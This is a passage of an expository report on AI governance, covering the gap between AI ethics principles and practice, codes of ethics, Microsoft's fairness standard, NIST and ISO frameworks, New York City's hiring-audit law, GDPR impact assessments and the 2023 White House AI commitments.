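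Differential privacy can also make a system less fair. The noise it adds obscures a pattern that appears in fifty records far more than one that appears in a million. Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues found in 2019 that when they trained image and text models with differential privacy, accuracy fell most for groups with few examples, including darker-skinned faces in a model that classified people by sex. A company that added noise to follow its privacy principle could therefore work against its fairness principle, and might not notice if it had also chosen not to record which group each person belonged to.

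The Census Bureau faced this problem in 2021 and gave up some privacy for fairness. Much of the final increase in its epsilon went to more accurate counts by race and ethnicity, which courts and officials need to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The ban on noise has reopened the question. In August 2026 The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) carried a warning that people were using the order to argue that the census should stop collecting data on race, ethnicity and sexual orientation. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Floats Barring Many Noncitizens From Census*, the administration has proposed removing those questions in 2030. A census without them could not reveal anyone's race, but courts could not use it to tell whether an electoral map splits up a minority neighbourhood.

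## 2018 to 2024: why companies and engineers did not fill the gap

Before a product ships, somebody has to choose its measure of fairness, its privacy limit and its tolerable level of danger. Doctors face choices just as open, because a duty to avoid harm does not tell a surgeon whether to operate, but medicine has turned its principles into working rules. Many AI principles resemble the four that medical students learn: respect for the patient's autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this resemblance was misleading because AI development lacked medicine's common aim backed by legal duties, its long professional history, its proven methods of putting principles into practice, and its ways of holding people to account.

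### The comparison with medicine

Doctors share the aim of protecting the patient's health and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. An AI company has no equivalent of a patient. Northpointe sold COMPAS to courts and counties, and it owed no such duty to the defendants the tool scored. Managers owe their main duty to shareholders, so Mittelstadt expected ethical decisions in AI to be a contest between interests, whereas in medicine they are closer to a joint effort. This is still largely true in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so.

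Even a shared aim may not be enough to put ethical principles into practice. Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, interviewed 14 people who build, study or oversee AI for fighting human trafficking, a field in which nearly everyone wants to stop exploitation. Many had sincere ethical commitments, but their professions and employers shaped which problems they noticed and acted on. An investigator tends to look for evidence that will support a prosecution, while a charity for survivors puts safety first. The data is also ambiguous. Features of escort advertisements that developers treat as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements by consenting sex workers, so deciding what to flag is both a technical and an ethical choice.

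Medicine developed its professional norms partly in response to its failures. The American Medical Association's first code, written in 1847, dealt mainly with doctors' conduct. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research followed the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. By 2019 AI had no comparable history, and its developers came from many disciplines with different habits. The computing societies' codes were short and gave little practical advice.

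*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that practitioners had become more aware of ethical problems and that work on these problems had become more professional and routine. But practitioners often still lacked training, expertise and support from their organisations. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft Research. Only nine of the studies included participants from Asia, so the review provides little evidence about Chinese developers.

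Doctors rarely reason directly from principles. They rely on precedents, hospital policies and ethics committees for much of the interpretation. In 2019, the methods available to AI developers came mostly from universities. These methods could help developers consider ethical questions and involve affected people in design, but could not show how far the finished product respected a value. Deng and colleagues found that companies now use many more toolkits and guidelines, but few suit a particular product or stage of work. Only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments. Researchers may have tested some tools in other ways, but so few experiments provide little evidence that the tools change what practitioners do.

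The law has changed more than anything else on Mittelstadt's list. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose the licence to practise. In 2019, AI developers faced few comparable penalties outside privacy law. The European Union and several American states have since passed laws on AI, but these mostly bind companies. Individual engineers still generally need no licence, and a professional society can only expel a member, which doesn't stop them from working. Mittelstadt proposed starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police.

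### An experiment with a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested whether it works as one, with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The developers were all in the United States and had at least five years' experience.

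Each participant imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short scenarios and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Most scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online. One resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in diesel cars kept emissions within legal limits only when it detected a test, and another the case of an engineer who took self-driving car code home from Waymo.

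The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any scenario, for students or professionals. The counts for these two scenarios show how little the answers moved:

| Chosen action | Students, code | Students, no code | Professionals, code | Professionals, no code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write software that evades a test | 5 of 29 | 7 of 34 | 21 of 49 | 21 of 56 |
| Copy company data to a personal drive | 0 of 29 | 1 of 34 | 5 of 49 | 6 of 56 |

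Two fifths of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, but none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story were. McNamara and colleagues suggested that reminding developers of scandals might influence them more than a code of ethics does, although students who follow such news may already have been more cautious.

With about 50 professionals in each group, the experiment would usually miss any difference between them smaller than 25 to 30 percentage points. On a scenario about collecting user data, 56% of all participants who saw the code chose one of the two actions, compared with 42% of those who did not. That gap could be chance or a modest real effect. The comparison group had also heard that the company valued ethics, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the ACM's text to a general appeal, rather than its effect compared with no mention of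 ethics.

A vignette also records only what people say they would do. It involves no impatient manager, launch date or job at risk, and a real engineer has more than two options, such as asking a colleague or delaying. Pressure at work could make people behave worse than their answers suggest. It could also make the code useful in a way that a questionnaire cannot detect, because engineers can cite the code when they want to refuse an order. Reading a text once also differs greatly from working for years under rules that an employer enforces. A meta-analysis of research on professional conduct, which Mittelstadt cites, found that having a code did not measurably change how often people behaved unethically. Codes made a difference only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

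### What practitioners reported

Interviews with practitioners show some of the pressures that the vignettes left out. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI at 19 organisations. Eleven volunteered for this work outside their official jobs, and more than half worked on it alone. One said that people responded to new issues by asking, "Whose job is this?" Most commonly, organisations acted only when bad publicity or regulators pushed them. Some practitioners took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica found out.

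For *Operationalising AI ethics* (2021), Morley, Kinsey and colleagues surveyed 54 practitioners and interviewed six in Britain. Although 91% of those surveyed thought it very important to design AI ethically, they disagreed on who should ensure it. Only 13% thought the executive team should hold any of the responsibility. Interviewees found the many sets of principles confusing, and several wanted enforceable standards. Similarly, 28% of those surveyed would have found ethical design specifications useful and about 13% had used them, while about as many had a code of conduct as wanted one.

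Cost was another obstacle. The practitioners found it hard to justify spending more than rival companies on ethical design without a clear return. Data protection law removes much of this problem for privacy, because every company has to pay. This may be why respondents most often said their companies followed the principles of privacy and security (41%), while autonomy and solidarity came last (7%). The sample was small, and Morley and colleagues warned that some respondents may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

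*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on 25 interviews, mostly with current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Colleagues were generally friendly to the ethics staff, but product managers controlled the time and money. Leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and ethics staff often saw a product only after its model had been trained, when a major change would delay the launch. Companies judged employees by figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics staff could rarely prove that their work improved these. Reorganisations also broke up the personal relationships that ethics staff relied on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Another interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help teams make a better product.

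One interviewee recommended a toolkit that measures how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers replied, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" Often there was no clear answer. The engineers were willing to do the work, but choosing a number meant deciding how much worse a product may serve one group than another, and nobody with the authority to decide that had done so.

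Objecting could also be risky for employees. One man who had started his company's work on AI ethics left because he expected to have to tell teams to abandon a launch and had no protection if he did. People from marginalised backgrounds often felt a stronger duty to speak up and faced more pressure when they did. Many interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models.

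Studies like these rely heavily on people whose job is to notice ethical problems, and who may think poorly of colleagues who obstruct them. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. They also interviewed a few people outside ethics work, including a director at a large technology company who said that he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical issues rarely surfaced there. Academics had repeatedly criticised the company, including his part of it, for racially biased algorithms.

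### The advantage of staying vague

A company has a reason not to answer the engineers' question in public. If it announces a threshold of 85% and its product reaches only 80%, customers, journalists and regulators can point to the failure.

American consumer law adds a legal risk to making promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It considers a statement deceptive if the statement is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. The FTC can act against a company for a false promise even if the company made it voluntarily.

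In 2021, Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app called Ever, settled FTC allegations that it had deceived its users. The company had told users it would delete their photos and videos if they deactivated their accounts. According to the FTC, until at least October 2019 it instead kept them indefinitely. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and had used some of those pictures to develop face recognition technology that it sold to other businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models and algorithms it had built from users' photos and videos. The company paid no fine, because the FTC generally cannot impose one for a first deception of this kind.

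If Everalbum had promised only to respect privacy, proving deception would have been much harder for the FTC. But vague wording does not fully protect a company. The FTC has brought cases over promises of "reasonable" data security, and it can challenge an unfair practice even if the company promised nothing.

Shareholders have also struggled to enforce general language. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company found that he had violated its standards of conduct. Investors sued, arguing that the company's statements about those standards had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017, reasoning that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and does not guarantee compliance.

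A company that publishes a precise promise takes on a risk that competitors with vaguer promises avoid. This does not prove that lawyers kept AI principles vague, and engineers' difficulty in defining fairness or safety would have led to some vague wording anyway.

### Responsible Care

An industry can try to remove that disadvantage by having all its leading companies make the same promises. American chemical manufacturers did this after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. In the late 1980s their trade association launched Responsible Care and required its members to take part. Members had to endorse guiding principles and work towards codes of practice on subjects such as pollution prevention and plant safety. The codes were much more detailed than most AI principles. But in its first decade the programme did not require outside inspection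 and had no real penalty for members that fell short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, who study business and the environment, tested the programme's results in 2000. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, so King and Lenox could compare members with non-members. They found that companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

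Their comparison does not show that joining made companies worse, since those that joined may have had harder problems to solve. In 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this and still found about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution at participants' plants than at comparable ones. But their companion study found that participation greatly reduced accidents, so Responsible Care had some effect even though it failed on one of its central aims. Companies may have worked harder to prevent accidents because the public notices an explosion more readily than a rise in routine emissions.

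King and Lenox used a public register of toxic releases. No comparable register existed for AI in 2018, so nobody could have run the same test on companies that had signed AI principles.

### Are the principles useless?

Munn (2022) argued in *The uselessness of AI ethics* that AI principles are meaningless, isolated and toothless. They are meaningless because a company can define a word such as "sustainability" to fit its existing plans. Munn notes that even the oil and gas industry promotes AI in the name of sustainability. The principles are isolated because engineers receive little ethical training and often work in sexist or racist company cultures, which principles about products do not change. They are toothless because nobody is penalized for ignoring them. When Google announced an outside advisory council on AI in 2019, it gave the council no power to veto a project.

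Munn also thought the principles did harm by taking money and skilled people away from better work. That work included addressing injustice in society and narrower, practical tasks such as auditing models, balancing training data and recording where the data came from. Munn cited the ACM experiment as evidence that codes do not change how developers work, but a small experiment with vignettes cannot support so broad a conclusion.

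Defenders of guidelines reply that Munn generalised from bad examples. At least one set of guidelines has more than 70 detailed requirements beneath its general principles. Guidelines can also require developers to choose between conflicting values, act on the choice and tell users about it. Such a requirement is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless. No score can satisfy every measure of fairness, but a company can announce which measure it chose, and outsiders can then check its results. Detail does not always help, though. One of the 70 requirements is to encourage a culture of ethical behaviour, and an auditor would struggle to say whether a company had met it.

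On enforcement, the defenders say that guidelines were never meant to work alone and that legislators or standards bodies can supply the penalties. They cite the CE mark, which manufacturers put on many products sold in Europe, often after certifying for themselves that the product meets European requirements. This example partly supports Munn, because the mark is backed by law and authorities can take a non-compliant product off the market. The defenders argue more convincingly that AI guidelines were still young in 2022 and that many already called for the audits and transparency Munn wanted. The slow progress that Deng and colleagues describe also suggests that the practice was immature rather than useless.

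Herzog and Blank (2024), in *A systemic perspective on bridging the principles-to-practice gap*, criticise the demand for clearly actionable rules. They argue that people often want such rules to speed up the adoption of AI or win trust, and that this is likely to turn ethics into one more technical task. They would rather have developers and people with direct knowledge of a problem work out together what a principle requires in a particular setting, with support from shared institutions. Their worry is reasonable, because an engineer given an 80% threshold can meet it without asking whether the product should exist. Several people told Ali and colleagues of a case in which the right solution was not to use AI at all.

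Research on corporate privacy, which Rakova and colleagues discuss, gives this view some support. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan found that ambiguity about what privacy required gave companies' privacy officers more authority, because companies relied on their judgement. But regulators could punish a company whose privacy officer judged badly. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed also had plenty of room for judgement, but they lacked authority and their companies faced no comparable legal threat, so they had to persuade product managers one at a time.

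## 2019 to 2025: attempts to write procedures for fairness and privacy

From 2019, researchers, companies and public bodies wrote many procedures for fairness and privacy, including forms to fill in, tests to run before a launch and audits to publish. Having a procedure to point to makes it easier for ethics staff to persuade product managers. Most of these procedures specify who must do what, but hardly any specify how fair or private a product has to be.

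### A catalogue of tools

Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019), in *From What to How*, surveyed the tools developers could already use. They drew a grid with five principles down the side: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice, and "explicability" (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone to account for it). They put seven stages of development along the top, from the business case to monitoring after launch. They checked more than 1,000 search results and reviewed 425 sources to see where each belonged among the 35 cells.

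To protect privacy, which the grid places under avoiding harm, developers could use seven principles of "privacy by design" for planning, a step-by-step impact assessment for the design phase, code that withholds any data a program does not need, and a structured audit for the finished system.

The tools in the grid clustered where the problem looked mathematical, above all in the cell for explicability at the testing stage. Typical examples are LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. The deployment column was nearly empty, and almost all the tools for doing good were meant for the planning stages.

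Morley and colleagues doubted that the explanation tools gave people much control. Some of these tools show what would have changed the outcome. If a lender refused a woman a mortgage because of her sex, it could tell her that a much higher income would have secured the loan. Even if that were true, she would not learn that she was refused because of her sex.

The vast majority of the tools also came with little help on how to use them. Code libraries often had little documentation and required expertise. The catalogue left out tools made for a single industry and any that companies had built for themselves, so it understates what existed. But a developer without access to those private tools would have found much the same selection as Morley and colleagues did.

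### Model cards and datasheets

Two of the simplest tools, datasheets and model cards, were adopted most widely. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those supplied with electronic components. The dataset's creators would explain why they collected the data, whom it describes, whether those people consented, how they cleaned and labelled it, and which uses to avoid. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed the model card, a short document that states what a model is for, what its makers tested it on and how well it did.

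A model card should, above all, report results separately for different groups and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among the pictures it labelled as smiling, the share of mistakes was much higher for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. Developers who use the card don't have to fix such a gap, and Mitchell and colleagues set no limit on how large it may be.

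Developers can also leave the awkward sections of a model card blank. In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Developers usually completed the section on training, but far fewer completed those on evaluation and limitations. By 2026 developers routinely published model cards for frontier models, though sometimes late. Since August 2025 the European Union has required companies that release new general-purpose models there to publish a summary of their training data, which makes part of the datasheet compulsory.

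### One goal in Microsoft's standard

In 2019 Microsoft wrote an internal standard for applying its short list of AI principles. Microsoft later judged this standard too vague, according to *Ethical AI 2.0*. The second version, which Microsoft (2022) published, is 27 pages long. It divides each principle into goals and each goal into numbered requirements, and matches some requirements with tools.

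The first of the three fairness goals, F1, is that a system should provide "a similar quality of service" to different demographic groups. It applies where Microsoft could remedy a difference by building the system differently. The table shows how F1's nine requirements would apply to an invented speech-recognition product.

| Requirement | What the team must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F1.1 | Identify groups at risk of worse service, including combinations | Black speakers; older women |
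| F1.2 | Check that the data covers them, and collect more if not | Record more Black speakers |
| F1.3 | Choose a measure and test data | Share of words transcribed wrongly |
| F1.4 | Write down the largest acceptable gap between groups, and any minimum level for all | A gap of 5 percentage points; at most 20% of words wrong |
| F1.5 | Test the system against those targets | Black speakers 28%, white speakers 18% |
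| F1.6 | Rework the data, features or training to narrow the gaps | Retrain on the new recordings |
| F1.7 | Record any justifiable reasons for the gaps that remain | Background noise |
| F1.8 | Document the results and decide how often to test again | Every six months |
| F1.9 | Tell customers which groups may still get worse service | A notice in the product's documentation |

This partly answers the engineers who asked Ali and colleagues' interviewee whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Under F1.4, somebody has to choose a figure and write it down before the test, but Microsoft does not say what the figure should be. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition systems from five companies, including Microsoft, which on average got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. A team that had set its largest acceptable gap at 20 points would have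 met its target despite this 16-point gap.

F1 by itself also doesn't stop a team from releasing a product that misses its target. The team must try to narrow the gap, explain what remains and tell customers. Microsoft admits in F1.6 that it is "seldom clear how to make such tradeoffs" and tells the team to consult a lawyer. If the product stops meeting a target after release, a separate requirement obliges the team to agree on a plan with its internal reviewers.

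The second fairness goal is more specific. It covers systems that affect who gets things such as jobs, loans, housing or medical care, and Microsoft chose to measure the difference between the rates at which groups receive them. Chouldechova thought this measure, called statistical parity, was better suited to hiring than to predicting crime. The team again decides how large a difference is acceptable.

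Microsoft's AI standard covers privacy in a single sentence, which requires systems to follow the Microsoft Privacy Standard, a separate document. By 2022 large companies already had privacy departments and procedures, largely because the law required them, so the AI standard needed fewer new procedures for privacy.

Under the new standard, Microsoft stopped offering estimates of age, gender and emotion from photographs of faces, gave existing customers until June 2023 to stop using them, and made new customers apply for access to face recognition. Outsiders cannot tell how the fairness targets have worked, because the teams record them in internal documents and customers see only the gaps that remain. *Microsoft Responsible AI Standard v2*, an undated guide for organisations that buy Microsoft's products, still treats the 2022 text as the company's standard.

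### Standards for the process and standards for the result

Microsoft's F1 mostly prescribes a process, so a team can follow every step and still ship a product that serves some people badly, provided that it documents the fact. Aviation regulators instead prescribe a result, such as no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and largely leave manufacturers to work out how to achieve it. The two best-known general standards for AI, like F1, mostly prescribe a process.

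In January 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body that develops measurement methods and technical standards, released its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*. The framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any industry. It groups the work under four headings. "Govern" covers who is responsible and what the organisation's policies are, "map" covers working out what a system is for and whom it could harm, "measure" covers testing for those harms, and "manage" covers deciding which to deal with first and how. Each heading breaks down into more specific outcomes. For fairness, the organisation should evaluate the bias it identified while mapping and document the results. For privacy, it should examine and document the risk.

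NIST says its AI Risk Management Framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. A single limit would hardly suit both a hospital and a games studio, and NIST, a federal agency with no power to regulate either, would have trouble imposing one. The framework therefore gives an organisation a sensible order of work and a common vocabulary, but an outsider cannot use it to show that a product is unfair.

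The framework is voluntary, but a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives some protection from liability to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review and otherwise substantially follows NIST's July 2024 guidance for generative AI. In April 2026 NIST began work on a version of the framework for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST is also revising the original. In July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST has not yet published the new text, so it is not publicly known how much of the material on bias will remain.

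ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, adds an outside check. It is a management standard, similar to the ones factories use for quality control. An organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself, have senior managers review the results and correct problems. An annex lists 38 controls, such as documenting where data came from. The organisation decides which apply and must justify any it leaves out. It can then pay an accredited firm to inspect its management system and issue a certificate, usually valid for three years with yearly checks. Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft hold certificates for at least some of their AI services. In July 2025 the standards bodies added requirements for certifying firms.

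A certificate confirms that an organisation has a working system for dealing with the risks it identified. It does not mean that an inspector measured a product's bias and found it acceptable, though customers often assume certificates prove more than they do.

Process standards can still change what organisations do. The closest evidence comes from ISO 14001, an environmental standard that has the same structure as ISO/IEC 42001 and sets no limit on pollution. In 2005 the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash compared certified and uncertified American plants, tried to correct for differences in the kinds of plant that apply, and found that certified plants cut their toxic emissions faster. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, had no outside inspection in its first decade and did worse. This gives some reason to expect that outside inspection matters more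 than a standard's wording. Nobody has run a comparable test on ISO/IEC 42001, and it would be difficult because there is no public register of how fair companies' products are.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further than any of these bodies by choosing an exact measure of fairness and requiring employers to publish the result. Its Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, covers employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city. Since 5 July 2023, these employers have needed an independent bias audit of the tool that is no more than a year old. They must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

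The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio. If a tool accepts or rejects candidates, a group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool accepts, and the ratio is:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose a tool accepts 60 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men. The selection rates are 30% and 50%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Since 1978, American federal agencies have used a rule of thumb that a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, suggests that a selection method disadvantages a group. This tool would have to accept 80 women instead of 60 to reach 0.8.

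The city did not adopt the four-fifths mark or any other passing score. An employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied with Local Law 144, although a rejected candidate might use the figure in a discrimination case. Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such a case, because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone.

Even this precise measure can miss unequal outcomes. Many tools give candidates a score, and the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. If 250 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the 50 highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those 50, no woman gets an interview.

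The auditor repeats the calculation for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but not for age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers may also leave out some of their past data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the omission. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, studied audits carried out under the law and found problems with the reliability of the data and which groups it covered. They sell auditing software, which gives them an interest in more demanding audits but also direct experience of the data.

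The definition of a tool mattered more than the formula. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. The law does not apply to an employer whose recruiters give the score the same weight as several other factors, and each employer decides privately whether its own use is covered.

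In a study that Lucas Wright and colleagues published in 2024, 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool is not covered. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", and they did not conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a posted audit had broken the law. Nearly all the audits they found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse figures also had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

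The city agency in charge of enforcement could have demanded the missing information. Instead, it mostly waited for complaints, which few people could make because candidates rarely know that software has screened them. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's enforcement. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found 17 possible cases, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that they called the enforcement "ineffective". The agency agreed to adopt most of the audit's 13 recommendations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter checks as a result (*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

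Local Law 144 therefore answers all six questions on paper, with a named actor, a formula, a deadline, an auditor and a fine. In practice, employers could decide for themselves whether the law covered them, and for two years hardly anyone checked. Europe's broader rules for hiring software have not yet been tested in practice. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for such systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

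### Impact assessments under the GDPR

European privacy law had a compulsory procedure before most of these instruments existed. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires an organisation to carry out a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Such uses include large-scale use of health records and automated profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects.

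Thomas Helbing's *Carrying Out a Data Protection Impact Assessment* sets out the four compulsory parts of the assessment. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, assess whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people, and state how it will address those risks. If the risk remains high after those measures, the organisation must consult the national data protection authority before starting. The authority can order changes or forbid the project. An organisation that skips the assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

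Authorities and courts have applied these powers to algorithms. In 2021 Italy's authority fined the food-delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million over the software that rated its riders and assigned their work, partly because the company had not done an impact assessment. In 2020, under a parallel British law for police forces, the Court of Appeal in London found South Wales Police's assessment of its live facial recognition cameras deficient because the force had wrongly assumed that scanning a crowd did not infringe anyone's right to privacy.

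The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, did not adopt a common European template for data protection impact assessments (DPIAs) until March 2026, almost eight years after the GDPR took effect. Some privacy professionals called the delay "mind boggling", according to PPC Land's *EDPB's first ever DPIA template finally lands but experts want more* (2026).

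The EDPB's *Template for Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) shows how a form can make an organisation decide how to apply a principle. For every item of personal data, the organisation must enter a retention period and justify it. A chatbot company, for example, would have to enter a period such as "30 days" for its chat logs, and a general statement such as "we protect privacy" would not be enough. The form also has boxes for the responsible management unit, the launch date, and whether each safeguard is planned, partially implemented or implemented.

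The form also has a row for fairness, with space to list measures and discuss whether they are effective, but it doesn't suggest any. The organisation also sets its own thresholds for the quality of its data, much as Microsoft's teams set their own gaps. The GDPR therefore doesn't supply the missing numbers either, but unlike any internal standard, it puts someone with legal powers in a position to reject a bad one. The public usually doesn't see the assessment, because the organisation decides whether to publish it.

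The template is optional, and organisations may use any method of analysis. Public consultation on it closed on 9 June 2026. The national authorities planned to adopt it after the consultation, either as their only form or as a model for their own, according to the EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026).

The GDPR may come to require fewer impact assessments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the law, with the stated aim of saving businesses money. Under one of them, information would no longer count as personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the people it describes. That company would then not have to carry out an impact assessment for it, even if another company could identify people from the same records. Member states' governments agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council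 of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

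## 2023 to 2025: the White House and Seoul safety commitments, and who kept them

Most fairness and privacy procedures assumed that a system had a known job, such as ranking applicants or assigning deliveries. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was a general-purpose chatbot with no such job, and rival companies hurried to offer similar products. Fortune (2023) reported that a surge of investment in these tools brought both public fascination and concern. Some of the concern was about bias and false information, but officials also began to worry that a later model might help somebody make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

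In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris met the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 21 July the White House announced that these four companies, along with Amazon, Inflection and Meta, had made eight voluntary commitments. Eight more companies joined in September and Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies.

The White House chose pledges mainly because they were quick. Binding rules would take time to pass through the legislature, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Officials presented the pledges as a stopgap. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which contains their full text, calls them "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies said they intended to keep them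 until regulations covered substantially the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), which announced the second round, described the commitments as a "bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, welcomed the pledges in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) but said they had to lead to binding regulation.

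The White House's voluntary commitments were meant as a stopgap until an executive order on AI. President Biden signed that order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The commitments outlasted the order because nobody revoked them.

### The eight White House commitments

Six of the eight commitments name something a company has to do.

| Commitment | Act it names | What it leaves open |
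|---|---|---|
| 1. Testing | Have staff and outside experts attack new models to find dangers | Which results should stop a release |
| 2. Sharing information | Set up or join a forum on safety | What to tell the other members |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Limit access, watch for insider threats, store weights securely | How strong the protection must be |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes for reporting them | How soon to fix a flaw |
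| 5. Marking AI content | Watermark AI-made sound and images, or attach a record of their origin | By what date |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each major new model | How bad a reported result may be |
| 7. Research on societal risks, including bias and privacy | None | How much research, on what, and by whom |
| 8. Helping with society's great challenges | None | What counts as help |

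The third commitment comes closest to a specification. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls. The companies promised to give access to unreleased weights only to people whose jobs required it, and to run a programme for detecting insider threats. They also promised protection consistent with what they gave their most valuable trade secrets, although that level depended on each company's existing practices. The promise applied only until a company chose to release the weights, as Meta had done with Llama 2 three days before the announcement.

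The companies listed the dangers they would test for: help with hacking or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, the effects of connecting a model to tools or physical equipment, a model's ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as bias. They did not promise to act on what they found, so a company could find that a model gave good advice on nerve agents and still release it without breaking the first commitment.

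The promise to mark AI content covered sound and images, but not text, and only from systems that a company introduced "after the watermarking system is developed". A company still working on its watermark therefore did not yet have to mark anything, and it had no deadline for finishing.

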